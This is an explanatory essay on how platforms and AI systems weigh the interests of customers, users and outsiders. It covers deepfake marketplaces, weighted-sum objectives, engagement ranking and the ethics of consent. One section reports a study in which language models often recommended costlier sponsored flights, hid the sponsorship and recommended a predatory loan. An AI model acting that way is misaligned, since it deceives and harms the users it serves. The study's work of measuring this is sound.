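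If the card company requires shops to charge card and cash customers the same price, and half of the customers pay by card, a shop that only covers its costs will charge everyone 101.50. Card users get back 1.50, so they are exactly as well off as before. Cash customers lose 1.50, although they have no dealings with the card company.

Each cash customer can recover her loss by getting a card. Once they all have cards, the price is 103 and everyone is 1.50 worse off than if the card didn't exist. No customer can gain by going back to cash on her own, since she would still pay 103. The card company benefits from the cost to people outside its service, because it gives them a reason to join.

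### Products people use because others do

Social media may work in the same way. A student who barely enjoys Instagram might keep her account because all her friends have one. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call a product a *product market trap* when many people feel pressured to use it because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist.

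To measure this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A randomly drawn price would determine whether the deal went ahead, so students had no reason to exaggerate. Next, they asked how much she would need if all the other participating students at her university were also being paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would want payment for a deactivation of all participants' accounts, including hers, or would pay to make it happen. They told students, truthfully, that they would carry out the large deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

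| Average in the 2023 draft | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs to quit when other participants are quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Amount a user would pay for all participants to quit, including her | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for the others to quit | $67 | $39 |
| Share of users who would be better off without the product | 64% | 48% |

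By the usual measure (the first row), TikTok is worth $59 to the average user. But this compares having TikTok with being the only person who has lost it. The average user would pay for a month in which they and the other participants all went without it. When asked why they still used the apps, students most often mentioned a fear of missing out. The Facebook experiment on advertising also asked people to quit alone, so it can't show whether users are glad that Facebook exists.

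The exact amounts are uncertain. The large deactivation was only a possibility, which students in the Instagram study thought about 45% likely. The figures have also changed since the draft. Brookings (2026) puts the value of four weeks of TikTok at $55, falling to $39 when fewer other people use it. Some students may also simply disapprove of TikTok. The team ran the same experiment with navigation apps and found that people wanted to keep them, which is evidence against a general dislike of technology but doesn't rule out a dislike of TikTok in particular. The published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), still reports the negative result for the two social networks. That result is good evidence that a student's willingness to stay on a platform doesn't prove she benefits from it. Whether the same is true of older people is an open question.

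Here the harm to non-users stays out of the price and also increases demand, because people can avoid it by joining. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies therefore have a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from other phones in green bubbles that some teenagers find embarrassing. A depicted person can't escape her harm by opening an account, so a platform gains nothing by frightening her into joining.

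### Reasons to police without being forced

Platforms do remove much harmful material that the law doesn't require them to. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) explains why a profit-making company might do so.

A platform's simplest reason to limit harm is that the harm falls on its customers. A marketplace that expects shoppers to come back will try to keep out dangerous counterfeits, though it has less reason to if most people buy only once. Social networks may remove hate speech because a tiny minority writes it and many other users dislike it. On sites funded by advertising, companies don't want their brands to appear beside disturbing videos, which gives the site a reason to moderate even if its viewers object less. Platforms also have reason to protect their general reputation and may hope to head off stricter laws.

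In the other examples, the incentive is weaker. Some shoppers knowingly buy cheap copies of branded shoes and are happy with them, so only the brand owner loses. The platform may remove the copies to keep her business if she sells a lot through the site, but it may leave them up if she doesn't sell there and they bring in new customers. A deepfake bounty resembles the second case because the buyer is satisfied and the victim brings the platform no business.

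A platform's size has two opposite effects on how much harm it internalises. On a very large marketplace, most of the brand owners and shoppers hurt by counterfeits will be users, whereas a small network of political extremists mostly harms people who would never join it. So a large platform should internalise more of the harm. But Lefouili and Madio also note that users find it hard to leave a dominant platform because they would have to persuade their friends or customers to move with them, so a large platform may lose few users even if it harms many of them.

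### Explicit-image services on Fiverr

Fiverr, a marketplace where freelancers sell services at fixed prices, is a useful test of these incentives because it is a mainstream company with a reputation to protect. It reports 3.5 million active buyers and more than $1.1 billion in annual sales. It bans sexually explicit material and, separately, deepfakes. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman looked at how well the bans were working in November 2025.

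The researchers searched Fiverr's public pages for terms such as "AI NSFW" and "spicy AI content", followed links to related listings, and collected 810 candidates. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified 593 of these as offering explicit AI-generated content. The true number was probably higher. In a sample of 200 listings that a researcher checked by hand, the model wrongly flagged none but missed more than a quarter of the explicit ones, often because only the pictures showed that they were explicit.

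The model classified 87.6% of the 593 listings as breaking Fiverr's rules, a surprisingly low figure given that the site bans all explicit material. It also flagged 82.8% for features that could be used to make deepfakes, such as face swaps. That category is broad, and only 22% of the listings offered to train a custom model or explicitly mentioned photographs supplied by the customer. More than half mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, and many sellers were offering invented "influencers" who don't resemble any particular person. Some customers may have wanted pictures of themselves. The study covers what sellers advertised, so it doesn't show how many real people were depicted without their consent.

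It does show that a written ban and a valuable reputation did not keep hundreds of prohibited listings off the site. Greed probably doesn't explain this, because the listings brought in so little money. Fewer than half had made a sale, and sellers with at least one sale had earned an estimated $575 on average, which suggests a total of about $150,000. The estimate leaves out buyers who wrote no review and counts every order at the lowest price, but even ten times as much would be less than 0.2% of Fiverr's annual sales.

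Fiverr also had weak reasons to police the listings. Customers got what they had asked for, so the company had little fear of losing them. Most other users would never have come across the listings, which made up 3.1% of the sample from four ordinary categories and did not appear among logo designers. Fiverr earns its money mainly from sales, so advertisers had less influence than on a video site. Ratings help buyers avoid bad sellers, but a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body cannot leave one. The listings could damage Fiverr's reputation only if somebody drew attention to them.

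Screening costs don't explain much either, at least for the obvious cases. An inexpensive, off-the-shelf model found hundreds of listings from their text alone. Sellers tried to avoid detection, for example by writing "Inst@gram" or asking customers to send a private message for adult versions, so a company that searched only for banned words would miss many of their listings.

A more charitable explanation is that Fiverr was removing listings and sellers kept replacing them. Dawoud and colleagues found that 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% in the ordinary categories, and interpreted this as rapid growth. They suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, in May 2025 may have sent sellers to Fiverr. But regular bans of earlier sellers would also produce a high share of newcomers, and the study could not include listings that had already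 been removed. The team gave Fiverr a list of apparent violations before publication. Fiverr had probably lacked information if those listings disappeared quickly and weren't replaced, but more likely lacked a reason to look if they stayed up or similar ones soon returned.

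## Combining several people's aims in one objective

A company that ignores everyone outside its business still has several groups to satisfy. Advertisers want sales, viewers want to enjoy themselves, and the company wants to make money. Software that serves all of them needs a single objective, so someone has to decide how to combine their aims.

### The weighted sum

The usual method gives each principal a *utility function*, which scores every outcome by how good it is for that person. For each outcome, the system multiplies each principal's score by a weight and adds the results. It then picks the outcome with the highest total.

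The best-known argument for this method is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a version for AI systems. The theorem concerns *efficient* policies, which cannot be improved for one principal without making things worse for another. It assumes that principals judge a policy by its expected utility, meaning the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and that they agree on those probabilities. Every efficient policy then maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with weights that stay fixed.

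Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. With equal weights the robot splits the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. If either person has more than two-thirds of the weight, that person gets the whole cake. All three divisions are efficient, since any change would leave Alice or Bob with less. The theorem gives the form of the objective but no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

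Whether equal weights are neutral depends on how we measure utility. If we record Alice's utility in units a tenth of the size, a whole cake is worth 300 to her and half is worth 200. Her preferences haven't changed, yet a robot with equal weights now gives her the whole cake, because 300 is more than the total of 220 from splitting it. Equal weights treat Alice and Bob equally only if one unit matters as much to her as to him, and we can't learn that from their choices. A profit-making platform avoids the question by counting money, so its weights depend on how much each side will pay and how easily it leaves.

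### Principals who disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell show what happens when principals have different beliefs. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer a deal that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green to splitting it. Each expects to get 27 from the deal (a 90% chance of a whole cake worth 30) and only 20 from a split. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't carry out this deal, since the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them.

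Critch and Russell proved that an efficient agent has to adjust the weights as it goes, multiplying each principal's starting weight by the probability that person had given to what the agent has since seen. If Alice and Bob start with half the weight each and the cake is red, Alice's figure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the weight, which is more than two-thirds, so she gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have moved to 60% and 40%, and the robot would have split the cake. Both would have wanted that too, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

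After a second forecast like the first, Alice would outweigh Bob by 81 to 1. Someone who is often wrong about the world ends up with almost no say, even though their wishes matter as much as before. They would have agreed to this at the start because they expected to be right. But an outsider can see that the cake deal produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while a split produces 40. The result describes what confident principals would sign, which is a weak reason to think a shared system should work this way. The result also depends on the loser keeping to the deal, as Critch and Russell point out for contracts.

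### Why principals exaggerate

The robot in these examples is given everyone's wishes, but real systems have to learn them from what people do. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts for one person whose wishes it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people. A person has every reason to show her wishes clearly when the robot serves only her, because it has the same goal as she does, but a robot serving several people pursues the total while each of them still pursues her own share.

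An office heating system might average the temperatures its two users request. If one wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22, honest requests give 20. The second user can get 22 by asking for 26. When her colleague notices, he will ask for something colder. In the follow-up paper *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found the equivalent trick for a common family of learning methods and showed that a computer can work out the best exaggeration quickly.

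A better averaging rule won't solve this. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that voting systems are open to strategic behaviour except in trivial cases, and Fickinger and colleagues apply his result to robots. They consider people who care mostly about what the robot does later and hardly at all about the demonstration they give it. In that case, if a method involves no chance and each person always has a demonstration that is best whatever the others do, then either one person dictates the result or only two results are possible. Exaggerating doesn't always help, though. When the first team simulated two people teaching a robot to move around a small grid, the second person did best by being honest when paired with one partner and by misleading the robot when paired with another.

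The follow-up gives the real case of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. Pranksters sent it large numbers of extreme messages, and within 24 hours they had taught it to make racist remarks. Neither Microsoft nor most users had asked for this.

People have more reason to be honest when they have to live with their own demonstrations. Suppose three people vote on three options, which are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to one voter, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the system breaks the three-way tie at random, so she can expect 0.33. If she switches to her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. Now suppose that voting means using the option for a while. Switching still gains her 0.07 in the final result, but she loses 0.1 during the vote by using her second choice instead of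 her first, so she votes honestly. The follow-up found that, across all the preferences such a voter could have, the share open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth.

Sending a platform a false signal can waste money or time. An advertiser who overstates what a viewer is worth may pay too much for the ad, and someone who watches a dull video to influence her recommendations loses the time. Pressing a "show less" button takes almost no effort. Behaviour is therefore harder to fake than a stated wish, although it may be a worse guide to what people want.

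Even honest choices don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If two people barely prefer option A and a third badly wants option B, A wins two votes to one, though B might produce far more total utility. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that learns only which option each person likes best can keep losing utility in this way for as long as it runs.

### Adding up predicted engagement

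Social media companies use a rough version of the weighted sum. Most earn money from attention, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that "keep people entertained" is too vague a goal for deciding which post to show next. So the companies predict what a person will do with each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

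A simple score would multiply the predicted chance of each action by a weight and add the results. Say a viewer has a 30% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 10% and 3%. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 5, the photograph wins 0.35 to 0.25. If a reply counts for 20, the angry post wins 0.70 to 0.50. The company can also add expected revenue to the score, and must then decide how many likes a cent is worth. Whoever sets these weights is choosing between viewers, people who post and advertisers, but the score adds up predicted actions, which may differ a good deal from anyone's utility.

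Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this difference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The team separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order and without advertisements, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

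Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the most recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings varied), but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site. A company that measured only time spent would have concluded that users strongly preferred the ranked feed, even though users reported liking its tweets only slightly more overall and its political tweets less.

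*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), compares the values that posts express with how much the site's ranking promotes them. It traces the feed's misalignment to tensions within engagement itself.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The re-sorted feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the viewer's own side. Abuse of the other side stayed at about the same level. The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a platform could do with millions, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Still, the results suggest that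 asking viewers what they want would fix some of what viewers dislike and much less of what harms other people.

Using survey answers in ranking need not hurt a platform's business. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that it can make users more likely to return. But platforms have few survey answers and billions of clicks, so clicks still dominate ranking.

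### Floors instead of weights

A company can avoid arguing about weights by maximising one side's outcome and setting a minimum for the other. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (Wu and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn did this in a job marketplace. Employers who posted jobs got a certain amount of free service before they had to pay for promotion. Reducing the free service led more employers to pay but risked making good jobs harder for job seekers to find. The teams responsible for the two sides could not agree on weights.

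LinkedIn maximised the employer measure while limiting how far job seekers' engagement could fall. It first ran an experiment with two levels of free service and estimated how each type of job responded. It then cut the free service where employers were likely to pay. Among the other jobs, it gave more free service to those where job seekers stood to lose the most. For the same gain from employers, the predicted harm to engagement was more than 10% lower than under a policy that considered employers alone. When LinkedIn tested the policy on live listings, the gain came within 10% of the forecast and engagement stayed within the limit.

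Wu and Yan don't publish the size of the gain, the number of jobs or the floor itself, so readers can't judge how good the trade-off was for job seekers. Managers set the floor by deciding how much lost engagement they would accept, which implicitly weights engagement against revenue. If a company stops where losing one more unit of engagement would bring in 3 more units of revenue, it is treating that unit of engagement as worth 3 units of revenue. Job seekers' gains above the floor add nothing to the objective. The floor also applies to total engagement, so some job seekers can lose a great deal if others' gains offset their losses.

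Guaranteeing a minimum to each member of one group can make results worse for another. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, simulated recommendations using film ratings, Amazon reviews and invented data, and guaranteed every seller a minimum number of appearances. When each customer saw a single recommendation, the guarantee barely reduced relevance, because nearly every seller was a good match for someone. When each customer saw ten, the strictest guarantee made the recommendations 15–25% less relevant. Moderate guarantees sometimes increased simulated sales, partly because popular items would otherwise have sold out.

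### AI assistants that carry advertising

A chatbot can weigh buyers against users within a single answer. OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, and travel and shopping sites already had assistants that recommend what the site sells. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when the two interests conflict. A simulated customer asked for a flight, and the model had two to offer. One was nearly twice as expensive as the other and came from an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The model's instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour such airlines.

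Eighteen of 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked for a particular airline that paid no commission, and the team recorded whether models mentioned a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether they said it was sponsored.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when suggesting an alternative |
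|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

(The second column averages the rates for richer and poorer customers and for different reasoning settings.)

A single score for loyalty to the user would be misleading, because the model that favoured the sponsor least in the first test was also the most likely to hide the sponsorship in the second. The team found no false statements about the flights. Models recommended the expensive flight to apparently well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. When a customer could afford only the cheap ticket, they still recommended the expensive one in 21% of trials. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time.

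Wu and colleagues also treated each model as if it were maximising a weighted sum, and estimated the weights by varying the customer's wealth and the commission. Most models responded to how much the price difference would hurt the customer, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Most also tended to recommend the sponsored flight beyond what these two factors explained, which looks more like deference to an instruction than a calculation of the company's profit.

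The companies that run these assistants can partly change the balance. Most models moved in the expected direction when instructed to consider only the customer or only the company. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often under either instruction, in many cases more than 90% of the time. All the models in the table have since been superseded, so the differences between them matter more than the exact percentages. A business can't assume that a new model will weigh its customers' interests as the last one did.

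Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about 30 tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in every one. The request did not solve the problem of harmful products such as the loan. Users also have to know to ask, which is hard when the assistant hides the sponsorship.

Simulated customers can't show whether real people follow the advice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. Many more people picked randomly chosen e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had ordinary placement in search results. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their choices. Sponsors clearly gained influence, but it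 is less clear whether buyers lost anything, because the choice between a book and a dollar is a crude test of regret.

### Competition between providers

If one company gives its users too little weight, they might switch to another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when switching would be enough to protect them, even if no provider shares any user's aims. In its model, each provider first commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the AI most useful to her, talks to it and makes a decision, such as which drug to prescribe.

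The main condition is that the providers' biases can cancel out. Suppose one drug company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell drug X, and its rival wants patients to recover but loses money when X sells. If the two biases are equally strong, averaging the companies' aims leaves only patient recovery, which is exactly what the doctor wants. More generally, for each user, some weighted sum of the providers' interests in that user, with no negative weights, must at least approximately match the user's utility.

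Suppose both companies offer the doctor poor advice and either could offer better. Since her utility is a weighted sum of the companies' interests, better advice that raises her utility must also benefit at least one of them. That company gains by offering it, and she switches. The market can settle only when each user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that had the information all providers share.

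This argument holds only if providers tailor their AI to each user. If everyone gets the same model, a provider may withhold information that would help one user because it would lead another to do something the provider dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which all the models end up nearly useless. Ruling this out requires the stronger condition that some providers' aims are themselves weighted sums of users' aims, along with further assumptions.

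The team tested both conditions on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition held fairly well, and held better with more models. Errors for the stronger condition were about 40% larger. But opinions on survey questions are a poor stand-in for commercial interests. If every provider earns more when people buy expensive products, all the biases point the same way and no positive weights will cancel them. The theoretical model also assumes that users can tell which AI serves them best, which is doubtful when many assistants hide who is paying.

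Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only users. Each user's utility in the model depends only on her own decision and the state of the world. Suppose a man wants a sexualised picture of a colleague, and one provider refuses but another agrees. He goes to the second, and competition has worked by the model's measure, which doesn't count his colleague's distress.

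## What an objective owes to people who give it no instructions

Suppose the man gains 6 from the picture of his colleague. He posts it online, where 10,000 viewers gain 0.01 each, or 100 in total. His colleague loses 90, so the picture produces a net gain of 16.

Some people think an image generator should do anything legal its customer asks. Others would count everyone's gains and losses equally, which here means making the picture. Others think making the picture without the colleague's agreement is wrong, however many people would enjoy it. And some would let a public process decide whose interests count and how much.

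### Serving the customer within the law

We expect a hired translator to translate a rude letter as written. Some people think an AI system should be loyal to its customers in the same way, so that customers can rely on it. They also think legislators are better placed than a software company to decide what people owe to strangers, since legislators can hear from both sides and voters can remove them. A company that refuses lawful requests on moral grounds imposes its own views on millions of people who never chose it.

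On this view, the colleague's loss matters only if the law makes it matter. The generator makes any legal picture, whether she loses 90 or 9,000, and refuses when a statute requires her consent, even if she would barely mind.

Relying on the law can be slow. Civitai launched its bounties in late 2023, but the United States had no federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes until 2025. A defender of this approach could reply that companies' own rules did little better in the meantime, as the explicit listings on Fiverr showed.

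### Counting everyone equally

Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, and see no reason to ignore a loss because the person who suffers it isn't a customer. They would use the weighted sum from the previous section and give the same weight to everyone the system affects. (Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but doesn't settle whose utilities to add.)

The result depends heavily on the size of the audience. Gains and losses are equal at 8,400 viewers. With fewer viewers, the losses exceed the gains, so a platform that follows the sum refuses the request. This protects the colleague from a picture that few people want to see but not from a popular one, even though she probably minds more when more people see it. Suppose she loses 30 when the picture goes online and another 0.006 for each viewer, which again comes to 90 for an audience of 10,000.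 If the audience doubles, her loss rises to 150, but the viewers now gain 200, and the net gain rises from 16 to 56.

Utilitarians can reply that this total leaves people out. Others who learn that such pictures are allowed may worry about being next, and if 10,000 people lose 0.002 each, the total falls from 16 to −4. Utilitarians can also refuse to count some pleasures, as Harsanyi wanted to do with sadism and malice. But many people who look at a fake nude bear the woman no ill will and may assume that she agreed to it, so excluding malice removes only part of the 100.

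### Who measures the 90

The decision reverses if the colleague loses 107 instead of 90, so somebody has to measure her loss to within about a fifth. The viewers' gain needs similar precision, because the decision also reverses if each viewer gains 0.0083 instead of 0.01, which would be a difference of less than a fifth of a cent if these units were dollars. Even the large Facebook experiment on advertising could only place the median user's gain or loss within a range of over $4 a month.

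Asking the colleague doesn't solve the problem. Like the office workers who exaggerated the temperature they wanted, she has a reason to say 1,000. If the company asks what she would pay to stop the picture, her answer depends on her income. If it asks what she would accept to allow it, she may truthfully reply that no amount is enough. Often nobody can ask her, because she doesn't know about the picture, and her loss would then probably count as zero.

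The company could use an average for pictures of that kind, but the same picture can embarrass one woman and endanger another. The Oversight Board is an outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Its decision *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) mentions an 18-year-old in Kohistan, a remote region of Pakistan, whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral.

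### Consent as a limit

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights are *side constraints*, meaning limits on how we may pursue our goals. Someone who only wanted to minimise rights violations would commit one to prevent five, but a side constraint forbids that one even if other people then commit the five. So a customer who says he will go to a less careful site if refused gives the generator no reason to help him.

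Nozick argued that people are separate. Someone who endures a painful dentist visit benefits later, but when a company takes 90 from the colleague so that others can gain 106, she gets nothing back. There is no larger being that both loses the 90 and gains the 106. Nozick left open whether a right could be overridden to prevent a catastrophe, but 10,000 people losing some mild enjoyment would not come close to one.

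T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Scanlon imagines a man called Jones who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him right away means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning, we would compare the colleague's loss of 90 with one viewer's gain of 0.01 or the buyer's gain of 6, never with the total of 106. This still involves weighing, so if she lost only 1, the buyer's 6 might outweigh it, whereas a consent limit would still require refusal.

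| Change to the example | Serve the buyer within the law | Add up gains and losses | Require consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Make it | Make it (+16) | Refuse |
| Only 8,000 people view it | Make it | Refuse (−4) | Refuse |
| She loses 110 | Make it | Refuse (−4) | Refuse |
| She loses 1 | Make it | Make it (+105) | Refuse |
| She loses 110 but agrees to it | Make it | Refuse (−4) | Make it |

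(The table assumes that the picture is legal.)

The consent limit depends only on whether she agreed. It therefore blocks some pictures that would hardly bother anyone, but nobody has to measure the 90. A deal is still possible. If she would accept 91, the others gain enough to pay her, but the buyer alone would offer at most 6, so somebody would have to collect the rest from thousands of viewers. Somebody also has to check that she really agreed, which nobody on Civitai could easily do.

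### News, evidence, satire and public figures

A rule that required consent for every picture would be absurd, because a newspaper could not print a photograph of a street protest without finding everyone in the crowd. People who defend a consent limit usually reply that they object to fabrication, and a news photograph records something that happened. A limit on fabrication would not protect the witness outside the courthouse, whose photograph was real. He was wronged by the false impression that he was the accused, which a clear caption would have prevented without giving him control over the picture.

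A sharper objection is that a consent rule would let wrongdoers suppress evidence, such as a video of a police officer beating a prisoner. A defender of consent can reply that nobody has a right to hide what he did to someone else. The prisoner's case is harder, because he may not want the world to see him being beaten. A defender of consent would blur his face or give the video to investigators instead of publishing it. The objection doesn't apply to deepfakes, because a generated picture isn't evidence of what it shows.

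Satire is a harder test. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* concerns an altered film poster that a Facebook user posted in August 2024. It put the faces of presidential candidate Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, on the two fools from *Dumb and Dumber*, who are pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed it under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", then restored it after the Board raised the case. The Board called the poster commonplace satire and warned that such removals could stifle criticism of candidates during an election.

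Neither candidate had agreed to appear on the poster, so a general consent rule would have let them take it down. Defenders of the rule can limit it to realistic sexual images. Anyone can see that the poster is a joke, and a cartoonist can call a politician a fool without making a believable nude. But someone then has to decide what counts as sexual and realistic, a judgment Meta got wrong in an easy case.

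Defenders of consent accept that public figures have given up some of their claim to control pictures of what they do in their public roles, but deny that this extends to their bodies. An actress's career gives critics a reason to discuss her acting, but doesn't justify anyone in seeing her undressed.

These replies work well for sexual deepfakes, which seldom have any value as news or evidence. They are less convincing for Civitai's non-explicit likenesses, such as a flattering portrait of a film star. The consent limit is therefore most persuasive when it is narrow. But whoever writes the rule will have to weigh what satirists and journalists would lose when deciding how narrow to make it, even if nobody weighs interests when applying it.

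### Letting the public decide

*Social choice theory* studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should use this theory to decide who gives feedback on a system, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it. Developers already make these choices, often without presenting them as political. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the typical process, in which companies have human annotators judge a model's outputs and then train a scoring function on the judgements. Under this process, a depicted person influences the model only if one of the hired annotators happens to think of her.

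Supporters of a public process say that people who will never agree about ethics can still accept a fair way to settle the matter. Baum (2020) argues that this gives AI a weaker foundation than it seems to, because society has no single combined view for a system to find. In Baum's terms, designers first have to choose whose views to include (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

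All three matter in the example. In a majority vote among the 10,002 people affected, the colleague loses by 10,001 to 1, even if the picture's harm to her is 90,000, because votes don't measure how much people care.

Suppose they vote on a general rule allowing such pictures before anyone knows who will be depicted. If everyone faces the same risk, each person can expect a net gain of about 0.0016 (16 divided by 10,002), so a self-interested voter would support the rule. But nearly nine in ten of the likeness requests that the Indiana team confirmed on Civitai targeted women. If half the voters are women and the depicted person has a 90% chance of being one, each voter can expect to gain about 0.011 as a possible viewer or buyer, but a woman can expect to lose about 0.016 as a possible target and a man only 0.002. Women would therefore vote against the rule and men for it, even if we generously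 assume that women enjoy the pictures as much as men do. The rule would pass if only the site's users could vote and most of them were men.

People who want a particular result can try to change who counts. A later paper by Baum, summarised in GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers extreme ways of doing this, such as fertility policy and genocide. A company that consults only its customers also affects who counts, though in a much milder way. Baum concludes that we need ethics to tell good influence from bad, so a public process can't supply all of its own ethics.

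Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining different people's views from combining different moral considerations. A vote combines people's views, but each voter still has to weigh the moral considerations and decide, for example, whether consent should override total welfare. The voters might well decide that it should.

OpenAI has tried a modest version of public input. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules for the company's models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update included several changes based on public input. The consultation was non-binding, and OpenAI decided what to adopt.

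### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to counting everyone's interests, with some fixed limits. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes that protect other people. When a customer's wishes conflict with an outsider's wellbeing, Claude should try to do whatever is most beneficial overall. It should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether Claude would cause it directly, whether it would happen anyway and whether anyone consented.

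In this weighing, harm that Claude causes directly counts for more than harm that someone else commits with its help, and damage to Anthropic's reputation also counts. Consent is only one factor. In Anthropic's example, a user wants information that could harm only himself, so his consent is a reason to help him. The document doesn't give a depicted person a veto.

Anthropic also lists seven *hard constraints* that Claude must never break. Like Nozick's side constraints, they hold whatever the benefits of breaking them. One forbids sexual material involving children, but none covers fake nudes of adults. Anthropic doesn't approve of these fakes, but leaves them to Claude's judgement and to more specific rules. Explicit content is off by default.

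Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose 1,000 men ask for a revealing picture of their wives and say that their wives have agreed. Each man gains 6 units from the picture, and each woman whose husband is lying loses 90. On these numbers, helping all the men does more good than harm as long as no more than 66 are lying. A strict consent limit would rule out helping any of them without some way to check that their wives had agreed.

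OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is closer to serving the customer within fixed limits. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed "root" rules first, then the company's other rules, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and finally those of users. People who give no instructions have no place in the ranking. The root rules protect some of their interests directly, and models should also consider what these people would likely prefer when an instruction is unclear.

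One root rule protects privacy, so a model may give out a mayor's office telephone number but not her personal one, whatever the user's reason. This protection applies even if the mayor doesn't know about the request. But OpenAI forbids its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and from pursuing the company's mission of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. It gives developers wide freedom, partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument doesn't apply to outsiders, who aren't customers and so can't switch to a competitor.

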